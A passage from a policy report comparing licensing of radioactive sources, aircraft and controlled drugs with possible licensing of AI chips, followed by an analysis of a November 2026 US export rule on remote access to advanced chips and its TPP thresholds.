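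Outsiders cannot check the database's accuracy because the government restricts access to it. However, the NRC publishes serious losses. Its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* records one missing source above the category 2 threshold in the year to September 2025. A radiographer in North Carolina returned to their vehicle after a night in a hotel and found that a device containing iridium-192 was gone. Police have not found it. In fiscal 2023 there were three thefts or diversions of category 2 sources, and all the sources were recovered (NRC, 2024).

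One loss among some 77,000 sources is a good result, but the tracking system may be only partly responsible. It can show who last held a missing source, but it could not have stopped someone taking the device from the vehicle. Sources are most at risk during transport. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency recorded 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material worldwide from 1993 to 2025. Almost 55 per cent happened during transport, and the share has risen to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade. The material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of the transport cases.

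Less dangerous sources go missing too. Canada's regulator, the CNSC, reports that licence holders lost four sealed sources in 2025 and thieves took another four. All eight were in the two lowest-risk categories, and none has been found.

### The undercover tests

GAO, Congress's audit office, has repeatedly used fictitious companies to test how regulators license the buyers of radioactive sources. In 2007 its investigators obtained a licence from the NRC, which made little effort to check whether their company was genuine, according to PBS News Hour's *Sting Uncovers Gaps in Government Oversight of Dirty Bomb Components* (2007).

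GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports a better result from the next test, in which GAO set up three companies with leased but empty premises. The controls worked in two of the three cases. In the third, investigators obtained a licence for a category 3 quantity, which is subject to weaker controls. Sellers then agreed to supply several such quantities, which together reached category 2.

From 2020, GAO tried again with five shell companies in four states, according to the NRC. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that the companies used fraudulent licences to buy material from two American sellers. GAO found that the purchases succeeded because they were too small for the stricter checks on large ones. It recommended that the NRC add security features to licence documents and make sellers verify category 3 licences. The NRC proposed new rules in response. In 2008 it had also proposed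 expanding its tracking by serial number to category 3 sources, but it now lists that expansion as not going ahead "at this time".

The two rounds of tests involved only eight companies, too few to estimate how often a bad application would succeed. But the later tests found weaknesses that could not have shown up in the loss figures, because a fraudulent purchase looks like an ordinary sale in the seller's records. An authority that licensed chips could commission similar tests from an independent auditor before relying on its own approval statistics.

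### Aircraft and airlines

Each aircraft on the American register needs two documents. The registration identifies the aircraft and its owner, and it ends when the owner sells. The airworthiness certificate confirms that the aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. This certificate passes to the buyer and stays valid as long as the aircraft is registered and its maintenance follows the rules. The authorities therefore check the new owner after a sale without inspecting the aircraft again. A chip licence could work the same way, with one record for the owner and another for the hardware.

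Airlines also need permission to operate as companies. The Department of Transportation reviews an airline's finances, managers and ownership, and American citizens must hold at least 75 per cent of the votes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately checks whether the airline can fly safely. The FAA's approval lists the airline's aircraft by registration and serial number, so a licence for a firm can also specify individual machines.

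When one airline rents an aircraft and crew from another, the airlines must send the FAA a copy of the contract. The FAA decides which airline has operational control, and that airline is responsible for the safety of the flight.

The aircraft register became unreliable. By 2010 the FAA doubted its records for about 119,000 of the 357,000 registered aircraft. Owners had moved, sold aircraft without reporting the sale or left forms incomplete. Registrations had no expiry date, so nothing prompted owners to correct them. The FAA made every owner register again over the next three years and introduced regular renewal.

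Certifying individual aircraft also gave no protection against a flaw they all shared. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, although the FAA had approved the design. In March 2019 the FAA grounded every 737 MAX flown by American airlines, which kept flying their other aircraft. An authority with a register of who holds which chips could similarly restrict one model if researchers found a dangerous fault in its firmware, without suspending any holder's whole business.

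### Controlled drugs

*Section 822* of the U.S. Code requires a company to register separately at each principal place of business where it makes, distributes or dispenses controlled drugs. Officials may inspect each place. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs the system and, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice, investigates a requested change to a registration as if it were a new application. Under this model, the example operator would need two registrations, one for each site.

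Whether a location needs its own registration depends on what happens there. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Separate registrations for separate locations* exempts a warehouse that only stores drugs for a registered business, but generally not one that ships them directly to other customers. Delivery companies and patients are also exempt. That makes sense for a patient with one bottle of pills, but a similar exemption for everyone who only uses compute would also cover a tenant with 6,000 chips.

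Distributors must report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to the DEA and watch for suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones. These duties did not prevent the opioid crisis. A congressional committee found that between 2006 and 2016, distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people. That was about 7,000 pills per resident. The pharmacies and distributors were all registered, but their registrations did not limit the total.

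The case against McKesson, one of the largest distributors, shows how poorly the companies watched for suspicious orders. According to the Justice Department, McKesson filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from its Colorado warehouse between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious. In 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million and to stop shipping controlled drugs from four of its distribution centres for several years. Each centre had its own registration, so the penalty did not have to interrupt supplies to hospitals across the country.

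The DEA already had much of the evidence. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the agency had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis and had not made good use of its sales data or its strongest powers. The distributors had less information, because each saw only its own sales to a pharmacy. In 2018 Congress required the DEA to tell distributors how much a pharmacy was buying in total, without naming their competitors.

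### Lessons for a compute licence

The radioactive-source tests and the opioid cases are both reasons to add up small transactions. Suppose a rule required extra checks only on orders of more than 760 H100s. A customer could avoid the checks by ordering 700 from each of five sellers, for a total of 3,500. None of the sellers would have done anything wrong. The authority would notice only if it received all five reports, matched the customer's name and had someone responsible for acting on the total. The DEA's experience suggests that the last of these is easy to neglect.

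Sellers should also confirm each buyer's licence with the authority instead of accepting a document from the buyer. The NRC already has an online system for this. Chip sellers could make such checks automatically, so there would be little reason to exempt small orders.

The history of the aircraft register is a reason not to make entries in a chip register permanent. If holders of chip licences had to confirm their records every year, officials could at least see which holders had stopped replying. The deadlines should be spread across the year, because with a single date the authority would receive millions of confirmations at once and could investigate few of them. Confirmation does not prove that the chips are where the record says, so inspectors would still need to check a sample.

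Britain's way of changing operators at a nuclear site would suit data centres because the old operator would remain responsible until the new one took over, and tenants could keep working throughout. This method would not help if the old operator had already gone bankrupt and sent its staff home, so the authority would still need a backup operator.

### Where the comparison fails

A hospital has to bring a patient to a radioactive source, and a pilot has to be aboard an airliner to fly it, so a regulator who knows where the object is also knows a good deal about who can use it. A regulator can't learn as much from the location of an AI chip, because the customers who rent it use it remotely. None of the four regimes was designed for remote use, so they offer little guidance on how to check those customers.

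The aviation rule on operational control only partly fits compute, because the FAA can normally find one airline that controls a flight, while a tenant and an operator share control of a chip. An authority could copy the duty to submit the contract, but it would have to split responsibility between the tenant and the operator.

Chips also differ from radioactive sources in how much harm one missing unit can do. One category 2 source can seriously injure someone, so a single missing capsule is worth searching for. One missing H100 barely affects the compute available for a large training run. American security rules add sources together only if someone could reach them by breaching a single physical barrier, such as a storeroom wall. This test would fail for linked data centres, because it would treat the example operator's sites as separate even while they trained one system.

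The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, roughly 260 times the number of radioactive sources in the American database. The example operator alone has almost a third as many chips as that database has sources. An average licence holder can count all of its roughly 55 sources in January, but the operator would need automated checks or sampling. Daily reporting is more realistic, because replacing 1,200 failed chips a year would mean reporting 1,200 departures and 1,200 arrivals, or about seven changes a day, which ordinary stock-control software could handle.

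An authority also can't expect AI chips to go missing as rarely as radioactive sources. At the sources' rate of one in 77,000, the world would lose about 260 AI chips a year. Epoch AI's median estimate was that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Many owners of old radioactive sources have to pay someone to take them away, while a restricted chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Opioids may be a better comparison for theft and resale because they also have eager buyers, although a pill is used once and a chip can be used for years.

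Old chips are also harder to remove from a register. The tracking system drops a source automatically once its radioactivity falls below the threshold. The missing device in North Carolina held 2.74 terabecquerels of iridium-192, which loses half its radioactivity every 73.8 days. The category 2 threshold for iridium-192 is 0.8 terabecquerels, so the time needed to fall below it was:

73.8 × log₂(2.74 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 131 days

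By early July 2025, little more than four months after it vanished, the missing source had become too weak for the system to track. An H100, by contrast, loses value as faster chips come out but can still do as much work as when it was new. The authority would therefore have to decide when a chip model was too old to matter, and it should consider how many of those chips still exist before it stops counting them.

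Slow reviews do much more harm when the equipment ages quickly. Waiting a year for a new licence uses up less than 2 per cent of the working life of a nuclear site, which may operate for 60 years, but would use up 20 per cent of the life of a chip that is useful for five years. A compute authority could ask the same questions as the nuclear regulator about a new operator's staff, finances and control of the site, but it would need to answer them in weeks.

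## How the United States export rule of November 2026 combines chip, site and firm

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", uses all three anchors. The type of chip determines whether the rule applies, the rule counts compute separately for each data centre, and the total includes only compute provided to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. The rule does not require a licence simply to hold compute, so a German data centre could rent 20,000 chips to a British developer without one, provided the developer neither worked for companies from restricted countries nor supplied them with models.

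### From selling chips to renting them

For years, American export rules controlled who could receive an advanced chip but not who could use it over the internet. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity remotely was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This apparently let Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies.

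BIS had already restricted part of this trade. In October 2023 it required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered renting them. Later guidance confirmed that BIS would enforce the requirement against Chinese companies' operations outside China. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, that guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

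BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip sales. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS has in mind: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance.

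### The questions in order

A supplier needs a licence only if the answer to every question in the table is yes.

| Question | When the answer is yes | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the item? | It is an advanced AI chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology | Chip |
| Is someone exporting it, re-exporting it or transferring it within a foreign country? | It crosses a border or changes hands abroad, or its use changes to a restricted one | None |
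| Is it for a data centre? | The data centre is anywhere outside the United States | Site |
| Does that data centre provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies? | It passes the threshold alone or together with linked data centres | Site |
| Are those companies restricted? | Their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo | Firm |
| Does the supplier know? | It knows, it is aware of a high probability, or the data centre will not provide the information | None |

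The usual exceptions to export licensing do not apply, apart from one exemption for recommender systems. BIS decides applications case by case. The rule also covers foreign-made servers that contain American chips. Export law normally disregards American parts if they make up a small enough share of a foreign product, but Holland & Knight explain that companies cannot rely on this if they have reason to know of a restricted use.

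The second question covers much more than ordinary shipments, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks. Suppose the example operator's sites were both in Germany and it had installed its chips for German manufacturers. It would need a licence if it later rented enough of those chips to a Chinese company.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States because chips installed there have not left the country, as National Law Review points out. The same Chinese company could rent the same number of chips in Texas without a licence under this rule.

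### Adding up one tenant's chips

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at the example operator's site A and 300 at site B, both in Germany. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the totals are:

Site A: 500 × 15,832 = 7.92 million TPP

Site B: 300 × 15,832 = 4.75 million TPP

Both sites: 800 × 15,832 = 12.67 million TPP

Neither site reaches the 12 million TPP threshold alone, but if the sites are linked, the tenant exceeds it by 43 chips. It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold, as these figures from National Law Review show.

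| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3.9 million | 4 |

With B300s, 150 chips at site A (8.1 million TPP) and 80 at site B (4.3 million TPP) would be enough to reach the threshold. A tenant with only two full racks at each site would be well over it.

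Whether the sites are linked therefore matters a great deal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities with a network connection that enables them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. On that reading, two sites might count as linked because they could work together, even if the tenant ran separate jobs at each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes sites that actually share resources and workloads. Large cloud companies routinely move work between data centres, so many of their sites would probably be linked under either reading. A company with two independent buildings would find it harder to know whether they were linked.

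It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the compute rented by different restricted tenants. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s at site A, each would have 7.9 million TPP, and together 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the point unresolved and expects operators to need a measure covering their whole customer base. Katten recommends tracking compute by customer group. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator would add up both figures.

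The threshold is low compared with those for large training runs. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year and take more than a decade to reach 10²⁶. The threshold is also less than half what a buyer could have received each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS is trying to limit restricted companies' access to compute in general, so it has reason to act long before any single tenant could train a leading model.

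### Which companies count

A tenant is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten lists 24 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group is restricted, wherever its staff work.

An operator can therefore suddenly need a licence because a tenant is taken over. Suppose a Chinese group bought a German developer that was renting 800 H100s across the operator's linked sites. The developer's staff, contract and chips could all stay the same, but the operator would need a licence once it knew about the purchase. The operator should require tenants to give notice before they change owners.

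The customer checks that BIS expects go further than the headquarters test, because they must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone located in a restricted country. If a Chinese investor held 20 per cent of the German developer, the operator's records should show the stake, although it would not normally make the investor the ultimate parent. Holland & Knight think BIS may interpret "ultimate parent" broadly and consider control as well as ownership. It is therefore unclear whether a small shareholder with the power to choose the company's managers would count as one.

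The rule also applies to some work that unrestricted tenants do for restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes three cases: the tenant trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in training one, or merely provides one. The third case could affect any developer with Chinese customers. It is unclear how much of a developer's compute would count if only one of its thousand customers were Chinese. Counting all of it would make the threshold very easy to cross, while counting only the compute that served that customer would require records few cloud providers keep.

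The 2023 requirement remains in force alongside the new one. BIS now says it applies if a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or uses more than half of a data centre's compute. At a small site, the more-than-half test could matter more than the 12 million TPP threshold. A Chinese tenant renting 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s would have only 9.5 million TPP but 60 per cent of the compute. At the example operator, 800 chips out of 24,000 are about 3 per cent, so only the new threshold would apply.

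### Who has to apply

The seller must apply before shipping chips to a data centre that it knows will pass the threshold. To show that it did not know of a restricted use, the seller must get information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew, and the seller must resolve the doubt before going ahead.

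This presumption gives sellers a strong reason to ask operators who uses their chips. Suppose the example operator ordered 900 replacement chips while a cloud provider was reselling access to 10,000 of the operator's existing chips. If the provider refused to name its customers, the seller might have to withhold the order even if none of those customers was Chinese. The operator would then have to choose between getting the new chips and keeping the provider as a tenant.

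The rule gives BIS information that its small staff could not easily collect abroad. But BIS would be relying on companies that make money from the sale, and answers that look complete may be false. Some honest data centres will also fail the test, because colocation landlords may not know who uses the servers.

After delivery, the duty can fall on the company that possesses the chips, even if it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale specifically mentions data-centre operators. In the example, the operator chooses the tenants, so it is a more natural applicant than the leasing company. Their contract should name the operator as the applicant, because the authorities might pursue either company if nobody applied.

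Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that it would need permission to switch the chips to a restricted use later. This warning passes the duty to the next holder, but without a register nobody outside the two companies would know who held the chips. BIS can also write to a particular company to say that it needs a licence for certain customers or destinations, so the agency can act on a specific suspicion without writing a new rule for everyone.

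### Ninety days for existing services

The rule has no permanent exemption for services that were already running. A data centre that provides a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then is not enough. Suppliers had a shorter grace period of 30 days to complete shipments already on their way.

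BIS does not define "significant", although WilmerHale say it appears to mean the 12 million TPP threshold. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) raises the more practical problem that the rule does not specify what happens to a data centre that applies on time but has no answer by the deadline. A temporary extension for complete applications would have avoided penalising operators for BIS's delays.

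The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions". If the example operator lost its supply of new chips, it could keep running those it had. If 5 per cent failed each year, its fleet would shrink from 24,000 to about 20,600 in three years. Losing new supply would seriously threaten a growing company, but would matter much less to an operator that planned to close in a year. WilmerHale also note that the rule does not identify which legal prohibition the 90-day licence would lift, so it is uncertain whether continuing an old service, without any new shipment or change of use, would itself be illegal.

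### The exemption for recommender systems

Compute does not count if it is used only for a commercial recommender system, which is an AI system that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. A Chinese video company could rent 5,000 H100s in Germany to choose which clips to show its users, provided the supplier told BIS who the customer was, how much compute the customer used and what checks the supplier had made. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, video or software.

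The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, but BIS would find it hard to verify that a tenant qualifies. The same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day. Even the operator's records might not be enough to distinguish the two uses, because companies also train recommender systems. BIS would probably have to rely on the tenant's contract and declarations, unless the tenant agreed to reveal something about its code.

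The published document also appears to contradict itself. Katten point out that the introduction gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, while the rule itself exempts them. Katten advise companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Five more countries and an approved list

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. This requirement depends on where the chips are going, whatever their use. A Singaporean buyer such as Megaspeed would now need a licence before receiving such chips in Singapore. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries subject to such a requirement.

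BIS will review applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces its export controls and works with American officials. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or put organisations on the Entity List.

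Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports their shipments every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report gives the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the number of units and the date. Serial numbers are not on that list. An official could therefore learn that 400 chips had gone to a company in Malaysia, but could not use the report to check whether the chips in the company's racks were the same ones.

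Under the exemption, otherwise identical sites can face very different requirements depending on who owns the operator. Suppose site B and its 8,000 chips were in Malaysia. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, the site would need about 400 replacements annually. An American operator's supplier could send them and file a report, while a Malaysian operator would need a licence covering them. If the Malaysian company bought the American one, later shipments would no longer be exempt. BIS may have more legal power over an American parent, but that does not prove that its subsidiary runs a more secure data centre.

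American operators get no similar exemption from the data-centre threshold. If site B provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese tenants, it would need a licence whichever firm owned it.

The United Arab Emirates has easier terms: most shipments of advanced chips there need a licence, but BIS will normally grant one. No licence is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on BIS's approved list. According to Legal 500, this approval does not override the data-centre threshold. A listed operator could therefore receive chips without a licence for most customers, but would still need permission to provide large amounts of compute to a Chinese tenant.

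### Approval for chip designers

Chinese companies could also design their own AI chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. The rule therefore requires a licence when a factory or packaging company transfers certain advanced chips, to any destination, for a designer that BIS has not approved or that does not qualify as "authorised". It also removes two ways for manufacturers to show that an advanced chip designed in certain countries is not an AI chip.

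Only designers from certain favoured countries and Taiwan can qualify as authorised. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for some Israeli designers, who need individual approval because Israel is outside those groups. This part of the rule licenses firms at the start of the supply chain, before there is a finished chip to register or a data centre to inspect. It can control unfinished products, but it also makes an honest designer's authorisation depend on where its headquarters are.

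### The January rule on sales to China

BIS had already relaxed its policy on direct sales while it was preparing to restrict remote use. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), it began considering licences to export some chips to China and Macau case by case from 15 January 2026. It had previously applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

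A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which is only just below the TPP limit, but the newer B200 and B300 do not. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

A volume cap limits the amount of each product sent to China and Macau, measured in TPP, to half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A company that had shipped 1 million H200s to those customers could send up to 500,000 to China. The exporter must also show that the sales would not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.

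Buyers must describe their physical security and customer checks. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, and confirm that military users will not have access. If the buyer rents out the chips, it needs permission to pass models trained on them to anyone outside the original application. These conditions combine a limit on the chip model with obligations on the buyer, but BIS relies heavily on information from the companies.

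The two rules together produce some odd results. The table shows how BIS would review a Chinese company's access to 1,000 chips, assuming that a rental used no more than half of the data centre's compute.

| Type of access | H200s | B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase for a data centre in China | Case by case, if the conditions are met | Presumption of denial |
| Purchase for its own data centre in Germany | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
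| Rental from another company in Germany | Case by case | Case by case |
| Rental in the United States | Outside the November rule | Outside the November rule |

As written, the rule gives a Chinese company a better chance of renting B300s in Germany than of buying them. That may be deliberate, since a German operator can cut off a tenant but cannot recover chips sold to a company in China. However, BIS has not said what it will consider when reviewing rentals, and it could reject most applications.

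### How many chips BIS approved for China

On the day the November rule took effect, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export law to publish licensing data for China (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). Companies had applied to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or about 26 per cent.

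The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba received approval for 225,000 chips between them, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. Together they account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former American official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

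EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the committee's records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The figures are therefore evidence of how BIS used its discretion, not of how much compute China received.

Even so, if every approved chip were an H200, the approvals would total about 13.9 billion TPP, more than 1,100 times the 12 million TPP at which the November rule applies to rentals. Officials who consider a Chinese company's rental of 758 H100s in Germany risky enough to review should be able to explain why they approved 150,000 similar chips for Tencent. They could answer that both transactions get individual review, but the public cannot judge those reviews without knowing what conditions BIS imposed.

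### Disputes over the rule

BIS argues that controlling remote use is a logical extension of controlling sales. The argument is persuasive as policy, because a customer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns.

The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale explain that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the agency authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The November rule partly avoids this problem by attaching its requirements to the chips and treating a change of use as a transfer. That argument looks stronger for a new shipment to a known customer than for chips that have been in a German data centre for three years, when the only change is who rents them.

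BIS also makes the contentious claim that its 2023 rule has always covered data centres that mainly serve restricted companies, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review treats this as retroactive, since many companies had understood that renting was allowed. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 gave them good reason to think so. Punishing companies for past rentals would be much harder to justify than restricting future ones.

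The BIS announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS must now interpret and enforce the rule. If the agency has doubts about the policy, its decisions on individual applications may matter more than the rule's wording.

Several gaps would remain even if the rule were strictly enforced. If a Chinese company rented 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, no operator would reach the threshold, even though the company would have 23.7 million TPP in total. The rule also depends on American control over the chips, so it would not apply to a data centre that used only chips outside American export law.

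### What a domestic licence could borrow

The rule's definition of linked data centres would be useful in any licence for large training runs. A domestic authority could also copy the requirement for new permission when the use of installed chips changes, since a chip register or site inspection would miss such changes. The authority would need clearer rules for adding up tenants and should publish examples of which connections make data centres linked.

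A domestic authority would have less need for the presumption of knowledge. BIS collects information through sellers partly because it cannot easily demand records from a foreign data centre. A domestic authority could require the operator to keep customer records and take the operator to court for refusing to provide them. It could also punish the operator for withholding information, without presuming that an innocent supplier knew of a violation.

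A domestic authority could not copy the thresholds unchanged. Renting 800 H100s, which together provide roughly 12 million TPP, costs about $14 million a year at $2 an hour each, so a general licence at that threshold would cover many universities and start-ups. The headquarters test would not help the authority decide which of them needed close supervision, because a local company can also train a dangerous model. Lawmakers would have to define the risky activity, which the November rule largely avoids doing by restricting companies from particular countries.

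The rule has produced little practical experience so far. It is already binding, although BIS is accepting public comments until mid-January 2027, and the deadline for existing services falls about a month later. Decisions on the first applications should show whether BIS will license rentals on workable conditions or use case-by-case review mainly to refuse them.
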